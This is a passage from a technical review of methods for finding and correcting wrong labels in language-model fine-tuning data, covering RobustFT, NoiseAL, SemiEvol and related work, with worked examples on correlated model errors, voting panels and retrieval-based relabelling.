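Wang and colleagues state that LAFT assumes the large model and the label will share the same wrong answer too rarely to matter. Their count of correct labels tests this assumption only on random noise. They also trained BERT on other kinds of noise. When they changed 40% of the newsgroup labels to a similar topic, LAFT reached a test accuracy of 82.0%, against 59.7% for plain fine-tuning. But an experimenter chose those label swaps, so there is no reason to expect the large model to make the same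 mistakes. On three datasets with real errors, the gains were smaller, at 3 to 5 points.

NoiseAL, from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels*, leaves the large model out of detection altogether. Two small models do the sorting: BERT and a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that has not been pretrained and memorises wrong labels sooner. After two epochs of ordinary training, each model compares the probability that it gives the label with a threshold that moves with the model's own confidence:

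$$\tau(t) = \lambda\, p(t) + (1-\lambda)\,\tau(t-1)$$

Here $p(t)$ is the highest probability the model gives to any class in epoch $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the threshold follows it. NoiseAL also fits two bell curves to the losses, as *MANTRA* does, to estimate the probability that each label is clean. If both models exceed their thresholds and the loss suggests a clean label, the example joins the clean set. If both exceed them but the loss suggests a noisy label, the models have probably begun to memorise a wrong label, and NoiseAL sends the example to GPT-3.5 for a new label. If only one model exceeds its threshold and the loss suggests a clean label, NoiseAL keeps the example as a hard case and trains on blends of such examples.

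On Trec, a dataset of questions sorted by type, Yuan and colleagues changed 20% of the labels to a particular wrong class. By the sixth epoch, NoiseAL had sent 915 suspect examples to GPT-3.5, of which 782 (85%) were mislabelled. Its clean set of 3,167 examples had only 22 errors. The hard set of 1,219 examples was still 19% wrong, close to the original noise rate, so being sorted into it was almost no evidence of whether an example was mislabelled. On film reviews with two possible labels, 75% of the suspect examples and 4% of the clean set were mislabelled.

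With 40% noise on Trec, removing the pair of small models lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 72.4%. With 20% random noise, removing them lowered accuracy by only 2 points. This supports the idea that a panel needs members that make different errors, at least when the noise has a pattern. RobustFT, by contrast, uses one model for every role.

### When the panel and the labels share mistakes

Real label errors tend to cluster on hard questions, where a model is also likely to fail. Suppose the panel is still right on 650 of the 1,000 questions, but all 300 wrong labels are among the 350 it gets wrong, and it gives the same wrong answer as the label on 60% of those 300.

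The panel accepts the 650 labels on the questions it answers correctly and 180 wrong labels that match its own mistakes, so 22% of the 830 accepted examples are mislabelled. It flags the other 170, of which 50 had correct labels. The middle row of the table shows a milder case, in which 210 of the 300 label errors fall on questions the panel gets wrong, twice as many as expected by chance.

| Where the label errors fall | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Flagged | Correct among flagged |
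|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 490 | 35 (7%) | 510 | 245 |
| 210 of 300 on questions the panel misses | 686 | 126 (18%) | 314 | 140 |
| All 300 on questions the panel misses | 830 | 180 (22%) | 170 | 50 |

In the last row, 71% of the flags are right, the highest share of the three. But the panel now catches only 120 of the 300 errors, and the accepted set, which RobustFT would use as its reference, is only a little cleaner than the original data. A developer who sees only the totals could easily mistake the panel's agreement with 83% of the labels for a sign of good data.

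*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 MMLU questions from HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while picking among the wrong options at random would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random picks.

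More accurate models agreed more on their errors. On HELM, expected agreement rose by about 14 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points if they came from the same company. On the second leaderboard, a shared company added 7 points, a shared architecture 8, and higher accuracy about 5. Most of the agreement was present even between models with no known connection. Two models on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

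Wrong answer keys probably inflate these figures, because when two models both give the true answer to a question with a wrong key, the leaderboard counts it as a shared mistake. Gema and colleagues estimate that 1.42% of MMLU's keys are wrong. At that rate, wrong keys could account for up to 6% of the joint errors of two models that are marked wrong together on 22% of questions, and up to 14% for a pair marked wrong together on 10%. Part of the extra agreement between strong models may therefore be agreement on the true answer, which is what a panel is supposed to find.

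The 60% rate also describes two models, so it applies most directly to datasets labelled by a language model. Models may repeat human annotators' mistakes at a different rate, so the last row of the table is an assumption for human labels. An attractive wrong option can mislead both people and models, but a model won't necessarily repeat a crowd worker's slip, such as overlooking a name.

Newer studies find at least as much agreement. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used three models to look for wrong answer keys in MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they picked the same option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% after shuffling the questions. The audit flags a key most strongly when every usable answer is the same and differs from the key, which happened on 134 questions (8.9%). Because the models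 share so many errors, the paper calls even these flags only "candidates". People found a similar error rate in the same benchmark, but the questions they found to be wrong may not be the same ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. On the questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers examined the ten questions with the fewest right answers, each of which at most one model had answered correctly. Only one had a plainly faulty option, which read "thirty percent (10%)". Another was ambiguous, and a third depended on a disputed doctrine. The rest were hard for other reasons, including two that needed a document missing from the prompt and one that depended on a court ruling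 issued after the models' training. A panel would have flagged all ten. False alarms were bound to be common because the experts had already removed most errors, but the example shows that models' agreement on a different answer can be weak evidence of a wrong label in specialised material.

Agreement can still help find wrong labels. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) used a language model to label items in networks, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and scored each label by how well it agreed with the labels of similar items. Correct labels scored 14 to 54 points higher than wrong ones on every dataset. But in one cluster, where 96% of the papers belonged to the same class, the model labelled none of them correctly, and its labels agreed almost unanimously. A score that works on average can fail completely on one topic, and a developer could not tell this from the scores.

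### How many votes is a panel worth?

A larger panel seems an obvious remedy, but extra votes help only if their errors differ. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measure this with a formula from survey statistics. If $N$ predictions have errors with an average pairwise correlation $\rho$, they are worth as much as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

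independent ones. With $\rho = 0$ this is simply $N$. With $\rho = 0.5$, two predictions count as 1.33 and five as 1.67, and no number can count as more than $1/\rho$, which is 2.

This correlation, unlike the 60% agreement on wrong answers, measures whether predictions fail on the same questions, whichever wrong answers they give. When $\rho$ is high, a second vote seldom corrects the first. If the wrong answers also match often, the two votes will seem to confirm each other.

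For repeated answers from one model, $\rho$ depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If a model always gets the same 65% of questions right and always fails on the rest, $\rho$ is 1, and asking again adds nothing. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open models on maths, science and general knowledge, and found values of $\rho$ between 0.64 and 0.93. Five answers from one model were worth between 1.06 and 1.40 independent answers, and 30 were worth at most 1.53. When they raised the sampling temperature for one model to make its answers vary more, the added variety was mostly among wrong answers, and the vote was no more accurate.

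Reasoning before answering did help. Most of the models had to answer before explaining, and the correlation between their answers averaged 0.81. For two models that reasoned first, it averaged 0.66. Voting among 30 answers improved those two models' accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points, but changed the others' by at most one point. This gives some support to RobustFT's second prompt. Its two answers come from different procedures, so they may also be less correlated than two answers to the same prompt. At $\rho = 0.66$, two answers would still be equivalent to only 1.2 independent predictions.

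Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that correlation leaves an error rate that no number of voters can remove. They consider yes-or-no questions and voters of equal accuracy $\alpha$, and assume that a hidden factor, such as the difficulty of the question, affects all the voters at once. As the panel grows without limit, the error rate of even the best way of combining the votes approaches

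$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\rho$ is the correlation that the hidden factor produces. For voters that are right 65% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 gives a floor of 29%. An infinite panel would thus remove only 6 of a single voter's 35 points of error. At a correlation of 0.2, the floor would be 19%.

On the multiple-choice questions in the Colombian test, the 15 models averaged 74.6% and their majority vote scored 84.3%. Fifteen independent voters with that average accuracy would have scored about 98%. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also beat the vote, with 90.5%. The vote fell short partly because the models' errors were correlated, and partly because it gave the weakest model, at 57.7%, as much weight as the strongest. Still, at least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

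When voters differ in skill, the usual approach is to weight them by their reliability. The Dawid–Skene method does this without verified labels, but it assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the true label. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which uses several language models to check accounting disclosures, points out that models with common training data break this assumption. It also cites a proof that correlated errors can change which label is most probable.

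### Different models and outside facts

Choosing models from different families lowers the correlation. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested a panel of five models with 7 to 8 billion weights, each from a different developer. The correlation was 0.54, which made the five votes equivalent to 1.58 independent votes. The best panel they could select, from models of various sizes, had a correlation of 0.37 and was equivalent to 2.01 independent votes. It scored 83.2%, 22 points above the average of its members but below its strongest member's 86.8%.

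Combining models from different families helped more with numerical estimates, such as a region's population. Averaging five answers from one model usually reduced the error by less than 10%, while averaging one answer from each of the five families reduced it by 26%. Bad reference answers also exaggerated the correlation between models' errors in this experiment. When Fortuna and Bertalanič left out questions whose official answer was implausible, the average correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.41.

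Turkmen and colleagues choose each new model for the panel by how much information it adds about the right answer beyond what the others provide. On medical questions, MMLU and film reviews, panels chosen this way did better than same-sized panels of the most accurate models. In one medical example, a mixed panel with an average accuracy of 72% answered correctly, while a panel averaging 81% failed because nearly all its members were GPT models that made the same mistake. However, the method needs questions with known answers to estimate which models tend to be right or wrong together, so a developer with only noisy labels would first need a trusted set.

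A simpler argument for a stronger panel is that it makes fewer errors. Suppose the panel in the worked example were right on 900 of the 1,000 questions, all 100 of its errors were on questions with wrong labels, and it matched the wrong label in 75 of those cases. It would accept 775 examples, of which 75, or about 10%, had wrong labels. That is less than half the rate for the weaker panel, even though the stronger one repeats the label's mistake more often when it errs. RobustFT gives up this advantage by using the model it is about to train, which presumably doesn't yet know the task well.

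Another way to use a panel is to compare its members' reasoning instead of counting their answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, which arranges several models' reasoning into a tree and finds the points where they diverge. Another model then judges which branch has the better evidence. Across four systems and four benchmarks, this beat majority voting by about 3 points on average. When the majority was wrong but at least one member was right, AgentAuditor recovered the right answer in 65% of cases on school maths and 82% on competition maths. It can't do this unless some member has the right answer, so it won't catch a wrong label that the whole panel repeats. It also needs the models to give their reasoning, not just an answer letter.

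Checks against outside facts, such as running a calculation or a database query, can break this kind of agreement because their errors have different causes from a language model's. Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or from answers based on authoritative sources, not from consensus. They tested the models without internet access, so they did not measure how much sources would help. They also cite an earlier study in which commercial legal tools that look up documents still answered incorrectly 17% to 33% of the time. Exact tools also need correct input, which the solver used to check FOLIO often didn't get.

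For many datasets no such tool exists, so a person has to do the outside check, but they can expose the problem without reviewing every example. Agreement alone isn't enough to tell whether the accepted set resembles the first row of the table or the last. An expert who checked 100 accepted examples would find, on average, about 7 wrong labels in the first case and 22 in the last.

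## How are flagged examples relabelled from a reference set?

A panel that disagrees with a label also supplies a replacement, but the replacement is often worse than the original. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with 30% random noise, 245 of the 510 flagged labels (48%) were right, compared with 195 of the panel's answers (38%). RobustFT therefore prompts the model again with similar accepted examples instead of copying the panel's answer, and then discards the half of the new labels in which the model seems least confident.

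### RobustFT's procedure

An encoder, which is a network that turns text into a list of $d$ numbers called a vector, first represents every question:

$$h = \text{Encoder}(q) \in \mathbb{R}^d$$

Questions with similar meanings should get similar vectors. For each flagged question, RobustFT finds the $k$ accepted questions with the most similar vectors, where $k$ is 3 by default. Only the questions go into the encoder, so a wrong label can't affect which examples the search finds. The model then answers the flagged question with those examples and their labels in the prompt:

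$$\hat{y}^{\text{ret}} = \mathcal{M}\big(q;\ (q_1, y_1), \dots, (q_k, y_k)\big)$$

Here $(q_1, y_1)$ to $(q_k, y_k)$ are the examples retrieved from the presumed-clean set. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

There are now two candidate labels: this retrieval answer and the reasoning answer from the detection step. A Review agent, which is the same model in another role, assesses both and writes the new label:

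$$y^{\text{new}} = \text{Review}(q,\ \hat{y}^{\text{ret}},\ \hat{y}^{\text{reas}})$$

The Review agent's inputs do not include the original label. This prevents a wrong label from influencing the review, but it also discards useful evidence, since in the worked example the flagged label is right more often than the panel's answer. The agent can restore a correct label only if one of the two answers matches it or the agent produces it independently.

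Luo and colleagues then score each retrieval answer with what they call entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(w_t \mid q, w_{<t})$$

where $w_1$ to $w_N$ are the tokens of the answer. RobustFT ranks the flagged examples by this score, keeps the lowest 50% with their new labels, and discards the rest. The kept examples join the presumed-clean set, and the model trains on both with the ordinary SFT loss.

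### The virus question, step by step

Suppose the panel flags the virus question because both predictions were C, "pandemic", while the key has B, "endemic". The three nearest accepted questions might ask for the word for a disease constantly present in a region (endemic), a sudden rise in cases within a community (epidemic), and an infection that passes from animals to people (zoonotic). Their labels help the model rule out the three wrong options, and it answers C with probability 0.97. The reasoning answer is also C, so the Review agent returns C. The score is $-\log 0.97 = 0.03$. If the median score among flagged examples is 0.20, the question stays in the training set with its label corrected to C.

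Suppose one of the three neighbours asks how to classify the worldwide spread of Covid-19, and its label is "endemic", a mistake that the panel shared. With this example in the prompt, the model might also answer "endemic" to the virus question, with a probability of 0.85. The reasoning answer is still "pandemic", so the Review agent has to choose between the two. If it chooses "endemic", it restores the wrong label that the panel had caught, and the filter lets the error through because the score of 0.16 is below the median. If it chooses "pandemic", the new label is right, but the score still measures the model's confidence in "endemic", because the formula uses the retrieval answer even when the Review agent has rejected it.

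### What the "entropy" score measures

In information theory, entropy measures how widely a whole probability distribution is spread:

$$-\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

For the probabilities assumed earlier for the virus question (0.90, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01), the entropy is 0.42. RobustFT's score uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote, so for the answer C it is $-\log 0.90 = 0.11$. This is the SFT loss divided by the length of the response, with the model's own answer in place of the label. Because the formula doesn't include the true answer, a low score shows only that the model was confident, and models are sometimes confident in false answers.

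Because the score is an average over tokens, it also depends on wording. If the model writes just "C" with a probability of 0.6, the score is 0.51. If it writes "The answer is C." and gives each of the other four tokens a probability of 0.99, the score falls to 0.11, although "C" still has a probability of 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.20, only the full sentence would pass.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in the Wild*, give two examples of this kind of score being misleading. They had a model summarise unlabelled program code and measured its loss on its own summaries. For a function that converts text to a number, or reports an error if it can't, the model wrote the meaningless "converts a string to s s". That summary had a lower loss than 83% of the summaries, while a good summary of another function had a higher loss than 52% of them. A filter that kept the half with the lowest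 loss would have kept the meaningless summary and narrowly dropped the good one. These examples show that a low loss doesn't guarantee a good summary, but because they were chosen, they don't show how often this happens.

### When does a new label beat the old one?

Consider the simplest form of relabelling, which replaces every flagged label with the panel's answer. Let $a$ be the panel's accuracy and $\varepsilon$ the noise rate, and suppose the noise is random. The share of all examples that are flagged although their label is right is $(1-\varepsilon)(1-a)$, because the panel must be wrong. The share in which the label is wrong and the panel right is $\varepsilon a$. Relabelling therefore increases the number of right labels only if

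$$\varepsilon a > (1-\varepsilon)(1-a), \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad \varepsilon > 1 - a$$

Relabelling increases the number of correct labels only if the noise rate exceeds the panel's error rate. In the worked example, the noise rate is 30% and the panel's error rate is 35%, so relabelling would reduce the number of correct labels from 700 to 650. At a noise rate of 50%, relabelling would raise the number from 500 to 650.

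The rule also holds for systematic noise. Accepted examples already have the panel's answer as their label, so after relabelling every example does, and a share $a$ of the labels is right, compared with $1-\varepsilon$ before. If all 300 errors fall on questions that the panel gets wrong, relabelling corrects none of them and replaces 50 right labels among the 170 flagged ones with wrong ones, so the net loss is again 50.

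Testing at high noise rates therefore favours relabelling. A panel with 65% accuracy fails the rule at 30% noise but passes it easily at 50% and 70%, the other two rates in RobustFT's experiments. If 5% of a dataset's labels were wrong, the panel would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) reach the same condition from theory in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*. They consider two classes of points separated by a gap, with each label flipped at random with probability $p$. A linear classifier trains on the noisy labels, predicts a label for every training point, and trains again on its predictions. They prove that the second round improves accuracy if $p$ is close enough to one half and the number of examples lies in a certain range. The lower end of the range grows roughly as $d/(1-2p)^2$, where $d$ is the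 number of features. The first classifier needs about that many examples for its predictions to be more accurate than the given labels, which are right with probability $1-p$. The method works because the classifier can correct wrong labels far from the boundary between the classes. Retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.7% in one simulation with a wide gap, but didn't improve it with a narrow gap.

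They also tested larger networks on data whose labels had been randomised to protect privacy. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are image datasets with 10 and 100 classes. The last three columns give test accuracy after training on the given labels, on the model's predicted labels for every example, and on only the examples whose given and predicted labels match.

| Data | Given labels right | Predictions right | Train on given labels | Relabel everything | Keep only agreeing examples |
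|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, more noise | 32.6 | 59.3 | 57.8 | 60.1 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-10, less noise | 76.7 | 89.3 | 85.2 | 86.7 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-100, more noise | 22.4 | 24.9 | 23.5 | 24.4 | 30.0 |
| CIFAR-100, less noise | 68.1 | 66.5 | 55.8 | 57.0 | 59.5 |

The bottom row is an exception, because the predictions were slightly less accurate than the given labels, yet training on them raised the network's accuracy by about a point. So the number of correct labels doesn't fully determine how well a model learns from them. Perhaps the second round went better because the network no longer had thousands of random errors to memorise.

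The last column matters more for RobustFT because it shows that dropping the disputed examples beat relabelling everything in all four rows, even in the third, where only 11% of the examples remained. The same happened when a small BERT model sorted news articles into four classes and about 35% of the given labels were right. It scored 69.2 after training on the given labels, 75.6 after relabelling everything, and 81.0 after training on only the 32% of examples where prediction and label agreed. To be worth doing, relabelling therefore has to beat both plain fine-tuning and dropping the flagged examples.

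### What retrieval and the filter have to add

If RobustFT dropped all 510 flagged questions in the worked example, it would train on the remaining 490, of which 35, or 7%, are mislabelled. Instead, it adds back 255 of the flagged questions with new labels, which brings the training set to 745. The noise rate of that set depends on how many of the new labels are right.

| New labels right, among the 255 kept | Wrong labels in the final 745 | Noise rate |
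|---|---|---|
| 38%, the same as the panel | 193 | 26% |
| 60% | 137 | 18% |
| 76% | 95 | 13% |
| 93% | 53 | 7% |

The third row shows the limit for a perfect filter on the panel's answers, which would keep all 195 right ones and 60 wrong ones. To exceed 76%, the retrieval and review steps must produce right answers that the panel did not have. They would need to reach 93% for the final set to be as clean as the accepted examples alone. A somewhat noisier set could still be better for training because it contains 255 more questions, which are likely to be harder than average.

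Finding new right answers is difficult because the model has already failed on 315 of the 510 flagged questions (62%), compared with 35% of all questions. RobustFT gives the same model another attempt at them, so the improvement has to come largely from the three examples in the prompt.

### What a model takes from examples in its prompt

Examples can teach a model the answer format. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested open models on two sets of maths problems, with and without worked examples. The examples seemed to help at first, but only because the scoring program took the last number in a response as the answer, while models without examples put their answer in a box. Once the program read the box, the strong models usually did as well or better without examples, and trying several retrieval methods to choose the examples didn't change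 this. Replacing half of the examples' tokens with "XXX" rarely did much harm. Some older and smaller models, such as Llama-2 7B, did reason better with examples. Llama-3.1 8B, RobustFT's main model, made only a slight gain, which the researchers attribute to chance.

In classification, the examples' labels are themselves strong evidence. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, had language models sort political texts into categories. One dataset contains reports of political violence in Pakistan in 12 categories, and another has sentences from party manifestos in 49. Adding the nearest training examples to a prompt that already defined the categories raised the score of Mistral-7B from 0.548 to 0.774 on the first and from 0.404 to 0.551 on the second. (The scores are F1, on a scale from 0 to 1.)

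The researchers then replaced the language model with a vote, taking the most common label among the same retrieved examples. This achieved 74% to 93% of the gain. On the reports from Pakistan, an average of 76% of the examples retrieved for a text shared one label, so the labels in the prompt strongly suggested the answer. The language model helped most when the retrieved examples' labels were divided. Randomly chosen examples lowered the score in every comparison.

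That advantage should carry over to some of RobustFT's datasets better than to others. Two similar financial sentences in FPB probably have the same sentiment, so a neighbour's label is a good guess. In MMLU, the letter C stands for a different answer in every question, so the neighbours' letters don't help identify the right one. The neighbours can help only by supplying relevant facts, such as definitions of "endemic" and "epidemic" that rule out two options.

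The help from retrieved examples seems to be small. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-supervised Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, tested Llama-3.1 8B with two retrieval methods that presumably drew on correctly labelled examples. The model's MMLU score rose from 66.4 to 66.6 with one method and 66.5 with the other. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more answer options, its score fell from 47.1 to 37.4 and 38.8. The largest gain was on ConvFinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports, where its score rose from 51.1 to 63.4 and 64.6. These scores cover all test questions, though, and retrieval might help more on the flagged ones, where the model has more room to improve.

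Even correct examples can do harm. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs of examples but kept every answer correct for its altered input. Accuracy often fell substantially on sentiment, logic and maths problems, especially with smaller models and harder tasks.

### Wrong labels among the examples

Earlier studies found that in-context learning for classification is fairly robust to wrong labels, but they often chose the examples at random. *Z-ICL*, a 2022 paper on prompting without labelled data, describes a "copying effect", in which a model's prediction leans heavily towards the label of an example that closely resembles the question. In its experiments, replacing correct labels with random ones hurt performance much more when the examples were those nearest to the question than when they were chosen at random.

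Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, found the same contrast on two classification datasets and then studied free-text answers. In one test, Llama-2 7B had to name the smallest structural and functional units of living things, and the prompt included an example question about the smallest unit of an organ. The model answered "Cells" when the example's label was "Cells", "tissues" when they changed the label to "tissues", and "Earth" when they changed it to "Earth". In the last two cases, it copied the label even though the test passage described the cell as the basic unit of living things.

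They then corrupted 20%, 40% or 60% of the examples available for retrieval. "Plausible" errors are wrong answers that GPT-4 wrote for the question, and "unrelated" errors are answers from a different task. Natural Questions has general-knowledge questions, SciQ has science questions with supporting passages, and GeoQuery has tasks that require writing database queries about geography. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference.

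| Dataset | Choice of examples | No errors | 20% plausible | 40% plausible | 60% plausible | 60% unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Random | 14.5 | 12.0 | 9.7 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Natural Questions | Nearest | 20.3 | 16.2 | 12.2 | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| SciQ | Random | 68.2 | 64.6 | 58.4 | 49.5 | 28.2 |
| SciQ | Nearest | 68.6 | 64.7 | 58.5 | 49.5 | 29.3 |
| GeoQuery | Random | 28.0 | 26.5 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 14.1 |
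| GeoQuery | Nearest | 44.2 | 41.3 | 38.5 | 34.9 | 10.0 |

Label errors removed much of the advantage of the nearest examples. On Natural Questions, the advantage fell from 5.8 points to 2.1 when 60% of the labels had plausible errors, and on GeoQuery, unrelated errors reversed it. Adding more examples to the prompt didn't help and sometimes made the results worse.

Plausible errors matter more for RobustFT, because an error enters its reference set only if the model's predictions support it. If errors were spread evenly, a noise rate of 7% would give about one flagged question in five at least one wrong label among its three neighbours. About half the flagged questions would have one at a noise rate of 22%, the rate found when all the label errors fall on questions that the panel misses. But systematic errors cluster, so some questions would have three correct neighbours and others would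 have three that repeat the same mistake.

The reference set is least reliable on the topics where it is most needed. With 30% random noise in the original labels, the formula for the accepted set gives a noise rate of under 2% on a topic where the panel answers 90% of the questions correctly. On a topic where the panel does no better than chance, 30% of the accepted labels are wrong, the same as before filtering. The panel also flags 75% of the labels on that topic, compared with 36% on the easier one. Many flagged questions are therefore relabelled from neighbours whose labels are hardly cleaner than the raw data.

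RobustFT compares its method with one that retrieves examples directly from the noisy training data. On classifying the sentiment of financial sentences, this retrieval raised Llama-3.1 8B's score from 75.5 to 83.8 at 30% noise but lowered it to 68.2 at 70%. On MMLU, the model scored 65.3 without retrieval, and 65.3 and 64.1 with it at the same two noise levels. The smaller effect on MMLU is consistent with its labels being answer letters. The letter for a similar question gives the model little information about the correct answer, so a wrong letter can't mislead it much.

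*From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports that an incorrect example near the end of the prompt does more damage than one near the beginning, partly because later correct examples can make up for an early mistake.

An example can have high perplexity because its label is wrong or because its question is hard. Gao and colleagues assume that similar questions are about equally hard, so they compare each retrieved example's perplexity only with that of its four nearest neighbours. If it ranks in the upper half of this group, they replace the example with a nearby one that ranks lower. On SciQ with 60% unrelated errors, this raised the score with nearest examples from 29.3 to 48.1, and with 60% plausible errors from 49.5 to 56.3. On clean data it sometimes lowered the score by about a point.

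RobustFT's confidence filter ranks all flagged examples together, so it tends to discard hard questions even when their new labels are right, which is the same weakness this method was designed to avoid. Ranking each new label among the labels of similar questions might better separate doubtful answers from hard questions.

### Starting from labels that are known to be right

Luo and colleagues introduced SemiEvol in *Semi-supervised Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* two months before RobustFT. SemiEvol works much like RobustFT but starts from a better reference set. In its experiments, 20% of each dataset has labels that the method treats as correct, 60% has no labels, and 20% is for testing.

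SemiEvol first trains the model on the labelled part of the data. For each unlabelled question, it retrieves the three nearest labelled examples, and four differently configured models answer. The trained model then compares the four answers and selects one or combines them. SemiEvol keeps the half of these final answers with the lowest "entropy". It uses the same formula as RobustFT but applies it to the final answer, so the score is always for the answer used as the label. Finally, SemiEvol trains the original model on the labelled examples and the kept answers.

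The rule for when relabelling is worthwhile doesn't apply to unlabelled questions, because they have no correct label to lose. A wrong new label still does harm, but discarding a doubtful one doesn't lose any label a person supplied.

| Llama-3.1 8B | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | ARC | FPB | PubMedQA | ConvFinQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 66.4 | 47.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 73.5 | 51.1 |
| Trained on the labelled part | 67.9 | 49.8 | 81.8 | 96.2 | 75.0 | 81.3 |
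| SemiEvol | 68.8 | 50.3 | 83.4 | 96.2 | 76.0 | 82.4 |

The labelled questions brought most of the improvement on every dataset except ARC. Adding three times as many unlabelled questions then raised scores by 0 to 1.6 points. Retrieval accounted for part of this gain. Removing it lowered the scores on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC by 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4 points, and removing the confidence filter lowered them by 0.9, 1.3 and 1.3 points.

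On FPB, correct labels for a fifth of the data gave a score of 96.2, while RobustFT reached 84.4 with a training set in which 30% of the labels were wrong. The untuned scores differ between the two papers (81.7 and 75.5), so the set-ups can't have been identical. Still, the gap between 96.2 and 84.4 is large enough to suggest that a developer with a noisy classification dataset should consider verifying a modest part of it before relabelling the rest.

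### Learning the pattern of errors

Another use for a small trusted set is to estimate which mistakes the annotators make. If people verify a sample, a developer can count how often each true class $c$ received each label $c'$:

$$T_{c,c'} = P(\text{label} = c' \mid \text{truth} = c)$$

These rates form a noise transition matrix. Suppose annotators labelled 30% of the truly negative tweets in the sample, and 90% of the truly neutral ones, as neutral. A model gives a tweet labelled "neutral" a probability of 0.8 of being negative and 0.2 of being neutral. If annotators' mistakes depend only on the true class, we can multiply each probability by the rate at which that class gets the label "neutral". This gives 0.24 for negative and 0.18 for neutral, or 57% and 43% after rescaling. Negative is still more likely, but much less certain than the model's 80%. RobustFT's Review agent would have only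 the evidence from the model.

The matrix suits data with a few fixed classes. Four classes require 12 error rates, but the 49 categories of the manifesto dataset would require 2,352, far too many to estimate from a small sample. The matrix would be almost useless for multiple-choice questions, because annotators don't confuse the letters B and C themselves. It doesn't work for free text, which has no fixed set of classes.

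Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, estimate the matrix without a trusted set. Their method, CANOLA, trains one network on all the data and another on a growing set of examples presumed clean. At first, an example joins this set if the first network's prediction matches its label; later, both networks' predictions must match. The published algorithm never removes examples from the set, so it keeps any mislabelled ones accepted under the easier early test. CANOLA then calculates $T$ using the second network's probabilities in place of the unknown true classes.

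A network then learns from the full dataset with this matrix built into its training. Once the loss has settled, CANOLA blends the network's predictions with the original labels, so a wrong prediction doesn't necessarily replace a correct label. It repeats the process until the labels stop changing. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on six image and text datasets, mostly with errors from automatic labelling tools, which are more realistic than random swaps. CANOLA reduced the error rate by about 25% on average and did better than the other correction methods in the tests. If the 25% is a relative figure, as seems likely, about three quarters of the errors remained.

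The paper also objects that methods that correct labels from neighbours can go wrong near the boundary between two classes, where similar examples may rightly have different labels. RobustFT faces the same problem with the virus question, because a question about a disease always present in one region may share most of its words with one about a disease that spreads worldwide.

### Using neighbours as a check

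A method can also use retrieved examples to check a new label after the model has written it. HINT, Gao and colleagues' method for program code, trains a model on labelled code and has it label a larger unlabelled collection. For each newly labelled piece of code, HINT finds the piece in the original labelled set that shares the most distinctive words with it. It then compares the two pieces of code, and their two labels, by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the text's length.

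When the nearest labelled function has similar code, HINT accepts the new label if the two labels are also similar and rejects it if they are far apart. It would reject "converts a string to s s" despite its low loss, because the nearest labelled function does almost the same thing and has the summary "convert s to int or raise". If the nearest function is too different for this comparison, HINT keeps the labels with the lowest loss. Together with a noise-tolerant loss function, this method improved one code model's results by 15% on summaries and 17% on detecting defects.

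The check is somewhat independent because the model writes its label without seeing the neighbour. RobustFT couldn't simply add the same test after its retrieval step, because a model that copied a wrong label from a retrieved example would agree with that example perfectly. RobustFT would have to compare the new label with neighbours that were not in the prompt.

All of these methods trade the accuracy of the reference labels against how close the reference examples are to the flagged questions. A trusted set is usually small, so its nearest example may be about something else, and Mishra and colleagues found that irrelevant examples can do harm. A presumed-clean set has closer neighbours but more label errors. A developer could gain some accuracy while keeping close neighbours by having people verify the accepted examples that the search retrieves most often. In the worked example, 510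 flagged questions with three neighbours each make 1,530 retrievals from 490 accepted examples, so correcting one reference label would improve the prompts for about three questions on average, and for many more if that example is retrieved often.

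## Does detecting and relabelling work, and which step does the work?

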